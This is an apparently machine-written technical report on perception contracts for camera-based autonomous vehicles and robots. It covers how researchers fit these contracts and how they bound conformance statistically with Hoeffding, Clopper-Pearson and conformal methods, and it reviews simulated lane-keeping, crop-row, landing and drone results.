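# Measuring how often learned perception contracts hold on held-out, shifted and real-world data

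## What a perception contract promises and what conformance measures

A perception contract is a specification for the software that estimates the state of a self-driving car, aircraft or robot from camera images. For each true state, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, the contract gives the set of estimates that the software may produce. Engineers can then prove that the machine stays safe as long as every estimate lies in its set. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed the method from 2022 onwards, first for lane keeping and farm robots, and later for aircraft landing and drones. An article in the magazine Nautilus illustrates the principle with a driver who knows that a faulty speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, and so can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

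No comparable certainty exists for a neural network that reads camera images. Researchers fit the sets to sample data and count how many outputs fall outside them. The worth of the safety proof then depends on that count and on how they drew the sample.

### The loop from camera to steering

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide such a machine into four components that run in a loop. A camera produces an image, which depends on the true state x and on environment parameters e such as light, fog or road type. Perception software turns the image into an estimate of the state, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics of the vehicle turn the command into the next state. Camera and perception together form one function, the observer o(x, e). With g for the controller and f for the dynamics,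 one turn of the loop is

next x = f(x, g(o(x, e))).

An error in one estimate changes the steering, and so changes the states in which the camera takes its later images.

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated electric car of this kind. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a 512 by 256 pixel image. Further code fits curves to the markings and computes the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane. The controller sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(K·d/v), up to the steering limit, where v is the speed and K is a constant. A textbook bicycle model then gives the car's next position and heading.

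Engineers can write down the controller and the dynamics of this car in a few lines, but not the observer. A requirement on the network alone would have to define a lane in terms of pixel values. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that it is also impossible to characterise formally which images a camera can capture for a given true state. Engineers can instead require the estimated distance to the lane centre to be close enough to the true distance. Mitra and colleagues stress that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove this relation, because the true distance is not an input of the network. Testing can check it wherever the true distance is known. A simulator provides that distance at no extra cost, while an instrumented test site is a more expensive source.

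### The two conditions and the safety proposition

Formally, a perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of observer outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it relative to a set of states, a set of environments and a region R that the system must not leave. Two conditions have to hold:

- Exact conformance: for every state x and every environment e in those sets, o(x, e) lies in M(x).
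- Correctness: the loop never leaves R when M takes the place of the observer, whichever output from M(x) occurs at each step.

Li and colleagues call the first condition simply "conformance", a word they also use for the probability that replaces it in practice.

By their safety proposition, the real system never leaves R if both conditions hold and the set of states includes every state the real system can reach. At the starting state, the real output lies in M(x), so the loop with M could also reach the next state. The same is true at every later step. Every real run is therefore also a possible run of the loop with M, and correctness keeps all of those runs inside R.

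The proviso about reachable states looks circular, because the contract is supposed to help find out which states the system can reach. Li and colleagues reply that a very crude overestimate of those states is enough at the start, and that the contract can then be used to prove a much stronger requirement.

Under this definition, correctness concerns known equations and code, which a computer can check. Conformance covers everything uncertain about the camera and the network, so evidence for it has to come from data.

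### Why the allowed error depends on the state

A car in the middle of its lane can afford a worse estimate than a car at the edge, as Astorga and colleagues observe. A simplified car shows by how much. Let d be its true distance from the lane centre in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let it be safe as long as d stays between −1 and 1. At each step the controller moves the car back by half of the estimated distance, and wind may push it up to 0.3 metres either way:

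next d = d − 0.5 × estimate + wind.

For the car to stay in its lane in the worst wind, d − 0.5 × estimate must lie between −0.7 and 0.7. In mid-lane, at d = 0, any estimate from −1.4 to 1.4 works, so perception can be wrong by up to 1.4 metres in either direction. At the edge, at d = 1, the estimate must be at least 0.6. If perception places the car more than 0.4 metres too close to the centre, the correction is too weak and the wind can carry the car out of the lane. The largest error that is harmless in both directions is 1.4 − |d| metres.

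A single bound for all states would have to be 0.4 metres, and many harmless mid-lane errors would exceed it. Mitra and colleagues treat such a uniform bound as the simplest special case of a contract. They write that it works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more.

Where the contract is strict also depends on what the engineers want to prove. Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error, a combination of distance and angle, never grow from one step to the next. The contract is then strictest mid-lane, because when a car is already centred and aligned, a wrong estimate can only increase its error. Their contracts therefore failed in some of the safest states. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the rule near the lane centre, where a little drift is harmless.

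### How researchers fit a contract

Li and colleagues define M(x) as a ball whose centre and radius vary with the state. They draw states and environments at random, run the observer and record its outputs. Ordinary regression gives the centre, which is the typical output at each true state and differs from the truth wherever perception has a systematic bias. They then compute how far each output lies from that centre and fit the radius to these distances by quantile regression, which finds a curve with a chosen share of the data points below it. For a share of 91%, each unit of distance from the curve carries a penalty of 0.91 for points above it and 0.09 for points below it, and the curve with the smallest total penalty has about 91% of the points below it. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) fits its contracts in the same way and keeps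 the same conformance condition, but redefines correctness to mean that the aircraft converges to its intended path.

A larger ball contains more outputs but makes it harder to prove the system correct. If M(x) contained every possible output, any observer would conform, but the loop with M would include outputs that steer the car off the road, and the correctness check would fail. When the check fails, the 2023 method splits the starting states into smaller groups, drops some environments and fits a new contract to the rest. The conformance that Li and colleagues report therefore describes only the environments that remain.

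Hsieh and colleagues also find the centre by regression, but they set the radius just below the distance to the nearest output that would break the safety requirement. Correctness then holds by construction, and the share of outputs inside M(x) depends on the data. Li and colleagues chose a target of 91% of the sample for their landing system before fitting, so a result slightly above that mostly confirms that the fit worked. Hsieh and colleagues set no such target, so their percentages measure how often LaneNet's outputs fall within the bounds that safety requires.

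The contracts of Astorga and colleagues are decision trees over sums and differences of the true and estimated values. A learner proposes a tree, and a solver searches for a pair of true and estimated values that the tree accepts but that would violate the safety requirement. Each such pair goes back to the learner as a counterexample, until the solver finds no more. Because these contracts can have irregular shapes, they can include harmless outputs that a ball would exclude.

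### Conformance as a probability

Real observers are unlikely to conform exactly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so "for every state and environment" gives way to a probability. Let D be a probability distribution over pairs of state and environment. The conformance of the observer is

p = E[1(o(x, e) ∈ M(x))], with (x, e) drawn from D.

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the output lies inside the contract and 0 when it does not, so its expected value p is the probability of an output inside. The violation rate is 1 − p. Researchers have no formula for the observer and cannot calculate p. They draw n samples from D and take the fraction inside, the empirical conformance:

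p̂ = (number of samples with o(x, e) ∈ M(x)) / n.

How far p̂ may lie from p depends on the size of the sample, and on whether its members are independent.

The number p is meaningful only for a specified D. Suppose that 99% of an observer's outputs lie inside the contract in clear weather and 60% in fog. If 10% of images come from fog, conformance is 95.1%. If half do, it falls to 79.5%, even though the observer and the contract are the same. Similarly, the landing contract of Li and colleagues scored 92.4% over the sampled states and environments and 98.6% on the states that simulated flights visited.

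Even p = 1 would be weaker than exact conformance, because the observer may fail in states to which D assigns zero probability. Also, p is not the probability that the vehicle stays safe. Hsieh and colleagues, who sampled states and environments uniformly, rule out that reading unless one knows how D relates to the conditions of real use.

### Inverse contracts

A vehicle on the road cannot observe its true state, so it cannot evaluate M(x) to check an estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) invert the map in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. An inverse perception contract takes the estimate and the vehicle's information about itself, and returns a set meant to contain the true value. Its error is the probability, again under a distribution D, that the true value lies outside this set. A set that covers all possible values has zero error but is useless to a controller,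 so Sun and colleagues penalise large sets during training.

A preimage computed from M has the same violation rate as M under the same D. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines the preimage of an output y as the set of all states x for which y lies in M(x), so the true state x is in the preimage of the observer's output exactly when that output is in M(x). In their experiments, however, Miao and colleagues trained a second neural network to map outputs back to states instead of computing the preimage from M. They report that its sets contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. That figure is for the second network and does not apply to an M fitted separately.

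### Different measures under similar names

Published percentages differ in what they count as well as in D.

| Work | Name of the measure | What it counts | Where the samples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | precision | outputs inside M(x) | uniform sampling in a simulator |
| Astorga and colleagues | precision | outputs that the contract sorts correctly into safe and unsafe | mainly simulated closed-loop runs |
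| Li and colleagues, 2023 | empirical conformance | outputs inside M(x) | chosen states and environments; also simulated closed-loop runs |
| Sun and colleagues | error | true values outside the inverse contract's set | test data for a quadcopter's camera |
| Miao and colleagues | conformance | true states inside the learned preimage | driving scenarios left out of training |

Conformance can also be measured over whole runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and computes an error bound for each. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a bound from ranked errors in earlier data so that it covers a new case with a chosen probability. The bound amounts to a contract that the output lies in a ball around the true value, but the probability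 attached to it is that the error stays within the bound at every step of a run. This probability can't be determined from the share of single outputs that conform. If 99% of outputs satisfy the contract and each run has 100 steps, the violations may all fall in one run out of a hundred, in which case 99% of runs have no violation, or each run may contain exactly one, in which case no run is free of violations.

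The two meanings of "precision" can also come apart on a single data set. Take the simplified car again, with a contract that allows an error of 0.4 metres everywhere, and ten images:

| True distance d | Estimates | Inside the contract | Car stays safe in any wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0.9, 1.0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | no | no |

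Six of the ten outputs lie inside the contract, so its precision is 60% by Hsieh and colleagues' definition. Astorga and colleagues would also give the contract credit for excluding the two unsafe outputs in the last row, which raises the score to 80%. If the contract instead allowed an error of 1.4 − |d|, it would also include the estimates of 0.9 and 1.0 in mid-lane, and the two scores would rise to 80% and 100%.

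A correct contract contains no unsafe outputs, so the second score always equals the first plus the share of outputs that are unsafe. The second score falls below 100% only when the contract excludes harmless outputs. If a perception system made dangerous errors on half of its images, its contract could still have a second score of 100%, with a violation rate of 50%.

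## What a count of violations proves: sample size and confidence

Suppose that 924 outputs in a sample of 1,000 lie inside the contract. The empirical conformance is 92.4%, but another sample could give a different count, and the true conformance p could be 91% or 94%. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from the sample that lies below p unless the sample has an unusually high share of conforming outputs. The confidence parameter δ limits the probability of drawing such a sample. A conformance statement therefore contains two probabilities. "At least 90% conformance at δ = 0.1%" means that at least 90% of outputs lie inside the contract, and that the method used to compute this bound gives a number above p for at most 0.1% of samples.

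### The Hoeffding bound

Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues both rely on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It assumes n independent samples and a contract that was fixed before anyone drew them. The inequality limits the chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The proof starts from the fact that a positive quantity with mean m reaches a level L with probability at most m/L. It applies this fact to the quantity exp(λn(p̂ − p)) and the level exp(λnε), for any positive λ. Because the samples are independent, the quantity's mean is a product of n factors, one per sample. Hoeffding showed that no factor exceeds exp(λ²/8) when the samples take values between 0 and 1. The probability that p̂ − p is at least ε is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

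Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Solving for n instead gives the number of samples that keeps the gap at ε:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

The published settings agree with the formula. For their landing system, Li and colleagues chose a gap of 1% and δ = 0.1%, which requires 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples, and they drew 40,000. For a racing drone, they chose a gap of 2% and δ = 1%, which requires 4.605/0.0008, or 5,756 samples, the number they report. Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images for each region of the state space and set δ to 10%, which leaves a gap of at most 6.2%.

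Halving the gap takes four times as many samples, whereas raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% (lowering δ from 10% to 0.1%) takes only three times as many. The formula concerns only the average over the distribution D, so the number of state variables does not affect the sample size. A drone with twelve state variables needs no more samples than a car with three.

### Exact bounds and the rule of three

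Hoeffding's inequality covers every variable between 0 and 1, including the one with the widest spread, a coin that lands on either side equally often. A conformance near 100% varies much less from sample to sample, so the bound is too pessimistic there. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If k of n outputs lie inside the contract, its lower end is the value of p that solves

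P(k or more of n outputs inside, given p) = δ.

Any smaller p would make the observed count even less likely. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use this interval in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* to model how often a vision system makes errors of each size. They prefer it to other intervals because it does not depend on large-sample approximations.

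The table compares the two lower bounds on conformance, both calculated for this report. Its first row uses the landing contract's sample size and result, and treats that contract as if it had been fixed in advance.

| Outputs inside the contract | δ | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,960 of 40,000 | 0.1% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| 270 of 300 | 10% | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| 300 of 300 | 10% | 93.8% | 99.2% |

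When a test finds no violations, the exact bound has a simple form. If the violation rate is v, then n independent samples are all free of violations with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives v ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With 300 images and no violations, the bound is just under 1%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 7.1%. Bounding the rate below one in a million at the same confidence would take three million independent samples with no violations.

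Peper and colleagues report that a simulated agent reached its goal in all 1,000 runs, with a 99% confidence interval for the success rate of 0.9947 to 1. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 5.3 in 1,000. The numerator is 5.3, rather than the 3 used for a one-sided 95% bound, because a two-sided 99% interval leaves only 0.5% on each side, and ln(1/0.005) is about 5.3.

A very low observed error rate can look more precise than it is. Sun and colleagues tested their inverse contract for a quadcopter on about 300 measurements from a manually controlled flight and report an error of 0.19%. One miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so 0.19% requires at least 526 measurements. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.9% for one miss in 526 and 1.0% for no misses in 300 (calculated here). In either case, even if the measurements were independent, the flight supports an error below about 1%, not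 below 0.2%.

### Using the same samples to fit and to test

Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval both require a contract that does not depend on the samples. LearnContract, the fitting procedure of Li and colleagues, violates this condition because it fits the contract's centre and radius to a set of samples and then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same set. As an extreme example, suppose M(x) contains only the recorded output at each sampled state and is empty at every other state. This contract's empirical conformance is 100% for any sample size, but almost every new output would violate it.

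LearnContract cannot go that far, because its centre and radius are smooth functions with few adjustable numbers. Li and colleagues do not estimate how much the reuse might matter, but a rough calculation is possible. If the procedure picked the contract from a list of K candidates drawn up beforehand, the bound would have to hold for all K at once, and the gap would be sqrt(ln(K/δ)/(2n)). With 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the gap grows from 0.9 percentage points for one candidate to 1.6 for a million. Regression chooses from a continuous range rather than a list, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that the landing figure is off by about one percentage point rather than ten.

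Li and colleagues' refinement step selects a second time. In one experiment, they drew 80,000 samples in advance, then repeatedly removed environments where the estimates were far from the truth, along with their samples. After six rounds, 62,638 samples remained, and empirical conformance had risen from 85.9% to 89.1%. They put the smaller sample size into Hoeffding's formula and conclude that an empirical conformance of 85.8% is enough to support a true conformance of 85%. However, environments whose samples had small errors by luck were more likely to be kept, so the remaining samples make the remaining environments look somewhat better than they are.

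A separate test set solves both problems. Once the contract and the list of environments are final, researchers draw new samples and count the violations. The bounds then hold however the contract was chosen. Hsieh and colleagues did this, fitting the centres on training images and measuring precision on other images.

A test set loses its value if it influences further choices. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states during three hours of simulated driving, kept 20% for validation, and chose the size of their network by trial and error. If they used the validation pairs in those trials, the score on these pairs is again partly a result of selection. The split can also leak information. The pairs are about two seconds apart on average, so a random split would put near-identical moments in both the training and validation sets.

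#### A bound that needs no test set

Sun and colleagues take another route and prove a generalisation bound, which limits the true error of a network by its error on the training data plus a penalty for the network's flexibility. Their contract is an ellipsoid. Let g be the distance of the true value from the ellipsoid's centre, scaled so that g = 1 on the surface. The training loss is 0 if the true value lies well inside the ellipsoid, and rises to 1 at the surface over a margin of width w. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²),

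true error ≤ average loss + (12/w) · L · sqrt(P/N) + ε,

where the average loss counts no sample as more than 1, P is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, N the number of training samples, and L the fastest rate at which g can change when the parameters change. Sun and colleagues remark that more samples bring the true error as close to the training loss as one likes.

We calculated whether the bound is informative at the paper's own sample size, N = 5,000. The network takes 15 numbers as input, has hidden layers of 64 and 128 units, and outputs 12 numbers, so it has 1,024 + 8,320 + 1,548 = 10,892 parameters. The square root is then 1.48 and the middle term is 17.7 · L/w. Because the error is a probability, an upper limit of 1 or more is uninformative.

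A very wide margin w does not help. The distance g is never negative, so for w above 1 the loss of every sample is at least 1 − 1/w, and this increase in the first term offsets the decrease in the middle term. The sum can only fall below 1 if L is smaller than 0.056, and the actual L is far larger. The quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid fits into a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. If the network gives positions in metres, shifting the centre of such an ellipsoid by 1 cm can change g by more than 0.1, so L exceeds 10. At that value, it would take more than 150 million samples for the bound to fall below 1. The theorem is correct, but all the evidence for this contract comes from the test flight.

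### Confidence over many regions

Hsieh and colleagues divide the positions and headings of their simulated car into as many as 8 × 20 = 160 regions and report a precision for each. Their bound, a gap of 0.062 at δ = 10%, applies to a single region chosen beforehand. If the bound for each of 160 regions can fail with a probability of 10%, 16 of them could be false on average. A safety proof that uses the contract in every region requires all the bounds to hold at once.

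The usual correction is the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. If each region's bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/160, all 160 bounds hold together with probability at least 90%. The gap becomes sqrt(ln(1600)/600), or 0.11 (calculated here). A region with 270 of 300 outputs inside the contract then has a guaranteed conformance of 78.9% instead of 83.8%. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial bound recovers most of this loss, giving 83.3% when all 160 bounds must hold together.

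The gap is much smaller for the average of the regional precisions over the grid. The 160 regions contain at least 48,000 images in total, so at δ = 10% the gap for this average is half a percentage point.

The correction has to cover every interval the proof depends on. Peper and colleagues study a simulated car that must drive out of a valley, with a network that estimates its position from an image. They divide the car's states into 1,008 tiles, record 100 estimates in each, and sort the estimation errors into 11 bins. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every tile and bin, dividing the allowed failure probability by the number of bins. As written, their algorithm does not also divide it by the number of tiles, although their safety claim requires the intervals to hold in every tile.

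At an allowed failure probability of 5%, this allows about 50 tiles to have a wrong interval. If all 100 estimates in a tile fall into the same bin, also dividing by the number of tiles would reduce the lower limit for that bin's probability from 94.1% with their division alone to 87.8% (calculated here).

### Frames from the same run

Independence fails most obviously for images from one drive or flight. If a shadow causes a lane perception error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next frame too, because the two frames show nearly the same scene. The second violation then adds little information.

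Let each run have m frames, and let ρ be the correlation between the inside-or-outside results of any two frames of the same run. The variance of a run's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent frames. A sample of R runs therefore carries about as much information as

R · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. For 30 runs of 1,000 frames and a correlation of 0.1, this is 30,000/100.9, or about 300. Recording at a higher frame rate would not help. As m grows, each run approaches the worth of 1/ρ = 10 independent frames and never exceeds it, so only additional runs add much information.

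Thirty runs of 1,000 frames is the size of the second test by Li and colleagues, in which 29,590 of 30,000 outputs from simulated landings lay inside the contract. Because the contract was final by then, the test avoids the problem of reused samples. Li and colleagues state the resulting 98.6% without a confidence bound, and the size of a suitable bound depends heavily on how one counts (calculated here, at δ = 5%):

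| Assumption | Number of units | Lower bound on conformance |
|---|---|---|
| All frames are independent | 30,000 | 97.9% |
| Correlation of 0.1 within runs | about 300 | about 91.5% |
| Only the runs are independent | 30 | 76.3% |

The value 0.1 is an assumption, since the correlation cannot be calculated from the published totals without the counts per run. If the 410 violations were spread evenly over the 30 runs, the sample would be equivalent to at least 30,000 independent frames, but if they all occurred in one run, it would be equivalent to about 72. The last row of the table applies Hoeffding's inequality to the 30 fractions, one per run. This method is valid for any correlation within runs, but it gives a gap of 22 points.

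The same reservation applies to the generalisation bound of Sun and colleagues. It assumes that the 5,000 samples are independent, but the quadcopter recorded them one after another while flying along planned paths.

### Split conformal calibration

The bounds so far start from a given contract and ask how often it holds. Conformal prediction starts from the desired frequency and returns the size of the contract. In its "split" form, the data that set the size are separate from the data that trained the perception system. The procedure has four steps:

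1. Fix the observer and a score that measures how bad an output is, for example the distance between the estimate and the truth.
2. Collect N new labelled cases and compute their scores.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the error bound q. If this rank exceeds N, no finite bound is available.

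Suppose nine images have errors of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.60 metres, and α is 20%. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.31 metres, so the contract allows every estimate within 0.31 metres of the truth. For α = 10%, the rank is 9 and the bound rises to 0.60 metres. For α = 5%, the rank would be 10, but there are only nine errors, and at least 19 are needed.

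The guarantee requires only that the nine calibration images and the next image be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It exceeds the bound of 0.31 metres only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens with probability 20%. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive frames of a run are not, and neither are calibration images from clear weather followed by a new image from fog.

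In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) restore exchangeability by giving each run a single score, its largest perception error. The frames within a run may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. The alternative, a separate bound for each time step combined through a union bound, quickly becomes impractical. Over the 90 steps of their simulated car, an overall miss rate of 5% leaves 0.056% for each step, and a finite bound at that level requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. With one score per run, 19 are enough (both run counts are calculated here).

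Waite and colleagues also split their 4,000 simulated runs into separate sets, using 500 to decide how to divide the state space, 1,500 to compute the error bounds and 2,000 to test the result.

The probability 1 − α is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, but researchers calibrate once and keep the bound. With nine calibration cases and α = 20%, there is a 20% chance that the bound covers less than 70% of future errors, and a 7% chance that it covers less than 60%. With 1,500 cases and α = 5%, the true coverage will nearly always be between 93% and 97% (calculated here).

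A guarantee with a separate confidence parameter δ, like Hoeffding's, requires a slightly higher-ranked score as the bound. For 95% confidence that the bound covers 95% of new cases, the score needed is about the 1,440th of 1,500 in ascending order, rather than the 1,426th under the standard rule.

### Failures that an average conceals

Conformal coverage is also an average over states, like every conformance figure for a whole distribution D, so it can meet its target even if the misses are concentrated in the states where they are dangerous. In the example with nine images, suppose that the errors of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.60 metres came from cars at the edge of the lane and the six smaller ones from mid-lane. The bound of 0.31 metres still has its guaranteed coverage of 80%, but the only error above it is one of the three at the edge. For the simplified car in the wind, an error of 0.60 metres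 is harmless in mid-lane but can be dangerous at the edge.

The regional figures from Hsieh and colleagues show such differences. With the finest grid, precision exceeds 90% in several regions but is close to zero around the lane centre, where their requirement is strictest. Those states are harmless, but a single average over the grid would be the same if the failing regions were at the edge of the lane.

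The concealed failures did cause accidents in driving simulations by Miao and colleagues. They used their learned preimage, which had 91.2% conformance on test data, to correct the perception of a car following another vehicle. They tested the correction in 45 scenarios that had ended in a collision or lane departure without it. Twelve of the 45 remained unsafe, and the logs of those twelve contain true states outside the predicted set.

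Nine of the twelve failures occurred with one steering method, pure pursuit. Each method faced the same 15 combinations of bad weather and road, with the same camera, networks and learned preimage. The correction succeeded in all 15 with a simple geometric steering rule, in 12 with a second method, and in only 6 with pure pursuit. Pure pursuit plausibly leads the car more often into states where the preimage fails, so the 91.2% applies to a different mix of states from the one this car encounters.

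Calibrating each region separately guards against this, but it divides the data. The three lane-edge errors in the example are too few for any bound at α = 20%, because the required rank is 4. Waite and colleagues divide the states of their car into up to seven regions and allow each an equal share of the 5% miss rate. With seven regions and 1,500 scores in each, this moves a region's bound from the 75th largest score to the 10th largest (calculated here), so a few unusual runs determine it. Geng and colleagues let the shares differ, so that a region with large errors can receive more of the allowed misses than a region with small errors. This tightens the bounds overall, but it places more of the permitted failures where perception is already poor.

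No sample can show that a contract holds in every state, because there are infinitely many states and the data never include most of them. The guarantee for a region is also an average, so a fault confined to a small part of the region can go unnoticed.

Even a state-by-state analysis can hide exceptions when its results are summarized. When Peper and colleagues check their model against new data, they compute for each tile the probability that the model's intervals contain the true error frequencies. They report the median over all tiles rather than the more cautious minimum, because tiles with little data lower the minimum. Under the same conditions as the original data, the median for their simulated agent was between 0.65 and 0.78. Even a median of 0.78 is compatible with a probability of zero in almost half of the tiles.

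## Tests in simulation: random samples and closed-loop runs

A driving simulator can place a car anywhere in its lane, at any angle, and render the camera image from that position. Researchers who sample states this way choose the distribution D, usually a uniform one. They can also drive the car using the observer's estimates and record the states it reaches, so that D depends on the controller and the observer's errors. This choice can greatly affect the result. For one simulated drone, the same contract held 72.4% of the time on the samples used to fit it and 93.6% of the time along test flights.

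### Precision maps for a lane and a crop row

Hsieh and colleagues sampled uniformly and scored each part of the state space separately. Their simulated car drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. They placed it up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and up to 15° off the lane's direction, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Their grids divide the positions into 8 strips of 30 cm and the headings into 5, 10 or 20 bands, so each cell of the finest grid covers 30 cm by 1.5°. In each cell they collected at least 300 test images and computed the precision, which they define as the share of LaneNet's outputs inside the contract.

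The published maps show high precision in dark green and precision near zero in white. On the finest grid, precision exceeds 90% in several cells. Every map has a white patch around the origin, where the car is centred and aligned with the lane. Two opposite corners, where the car is far from the centre and points out of the lane, are also white.

The patch at the origin appears because the contract requires that the tracking error, here √(d² + ψ²), never grow. Suppose the car is centred and aligned, but LaneNet outputs an angle of 0.05 radians, or about 3°. The controller steers by 3°, and a tenth of a second later the car is 1.4 cm from the centre and has turned by half a degree (calculated here). This is harmless, but the contract has to exclude the output because the tracking error has grown from zero. Close to the origin, the largest ball free of such outputs has a radius of almost zero,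 so LaneNet's output would have to be almost exactly right to fall inside it. In some cells, even LaneNet's average output would make the error grow, so M(x) is empty and the precision is zero by definition.

When Hsieh and colleagues changed the requirement but kept LaneNet the same, the white area moved. With the distance |d| alone as the error, it became a band along the centre line that covered all headings. They also tried |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, the size of the steering angle the controller would choose with perfect perception. The band then ran diagonally, through states in which the car is off centre but already points back at the angle the controller aims for. When they required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit of 1.27, the white cells at the centre disappeared.

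The two corners stayed white, and the low precision there reflects a real fault. When a car is 1.2 metres from the centre and points 15° outwards, the controller with perfect perception would steer 26° back towards the lane, but about 6° is enough to keep the tracking error below 1.27 (calculated here). The requirement therefore allows large perception errors in this state, but LaneNet's errors are apparently even larger. Astorga and colleagues, who studied the same simulated car, report that perception often fails in such states and that the controller then steers the car off the road.

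Precision rises as the grid gets finer. In a smaller cell, a linear function fits LaneNet's average output better. The radius can also be larger, because the worst state in each cell sets the radius for the whole cell. In the simplified example of the car in the wind, an error of up to 1.4 − |d| metres is harmless. A single cell from the lane centre to the edge would have a radius of 0.4 metres. With four cells, the radii would be 1.15, 0.9, 0.65 and 0.4 metres. However fine the grid, the radius at the very edge stays at 0.4 metres. The white patch similarly remains even in the finest grid of Hsieh and colleagues. They also tried 32 regions bounded by lines of equal tracking error instead of a rectangular grid, and found the same low scores at the centre and in the two corners.

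The second system is a farm robot that drives between crop rows 76 cm apart. A different network, ResNet-18, estimates the robot's distance from the middle and its angle to the rows. The images come from five simulated fields, three with corn and two with tobacco, at various stages of growth. Maps of up to 20 × 20 cells cover positions up to 23 cm from the middle and headings up to 30°. The maps show a white band where the robot's error measure is close to zero and white spots in two corners, and precision is higher in smaller cells. The vehicle, network and surroundings all differ from those in the car system, so the pattern probably comes from the type of contract and requirement rather than from LaneNet.

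A precision map locates the states in which a contract fails. It has no information on how often the vehicle gets into them.

### Runs with the observer at the wheel

Hsieh and colleagues also ran closed-loop simulations, which did not measure precision. They replaced LaneNet with the contract, drew a random output from M(x) at each step, and compared the car's tracking error with that of a car using LaneNet. Over 50 three-second runs, the average errors were close, even though Hsieh and colleagues used their coarsest and least precise contract. Each run began 0.6 to 0.9 metres from the lane centre. By this report's calculation, even a car with perfect perception would still be 16 to 23 cm away after three seconds, so the runs ended before the car had settled at the centre, where the contract is weakest. Similar averages also do not rule out occasional LaneNet errors far outside the contract.

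Astorga and colleagues tested their contracts on the observer's actual outputs. They fitted the lane contracts to 24,144 uniformly sampled images, then tested them on 800 runs of 20 seconds in which the car steered using LaneNet's output. These runs produced at least 320,000 pairs of true and estimated values. For the crop robot, they fitted the contracts to 7,733 images and tested them on 400 runs of 10 seconds, which produced more than 80,000 pairs.

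They call a region of the state space safe if every fitting image in it led to an output that met the requirement, and unsafe otherwise. The first precision maps use their strict requirement. The relaxed requirement lets the tracking error grow as long as it stays below 1, which raises the number of safe lane regions from 22 to 30 out of 40. Some contracts depend only on the errors in distance and angle, while others use the true and estimated distance and angle as four separate variables.

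| System | Requirement | Variables in the contract | Precision in safe regions | Precision in unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane tracking | strict | two errors | 90.44% | 90.72% |
| Lane tracking | strict | four values | 91.58% | 53.58% |
| Lane tracking | relaxed | two errors | 99.91% | 79.59% |
| Lane tracking | relaxed | four values | 99.89% | 88.57% |
| Crop rows | relaxed | two errors | 100.0% | 83.33% |
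| Crop rows | relaxed | four values | 100.0% | 99.49% |

Precision in this table is the share of outputs that the contract correctly classifies as harmless or unsafe, so it is an upper limit on conformance. In the configuration with 53.58% precision, about 46% of the outputs were harmless but fell outside the contract.

Unsafe outputs should be rare in the safe regions, where the fitting images contained none, so conformance there is probably close to the figures in the table. Conformance could be much lower in the unsafe regions. The upper limits also depend on the contracts being correct, and Astorga and colleagues accepted some without a complete proof. They did so because numerical inaccuracies made their solver return counterexamples that the contract already excluded.

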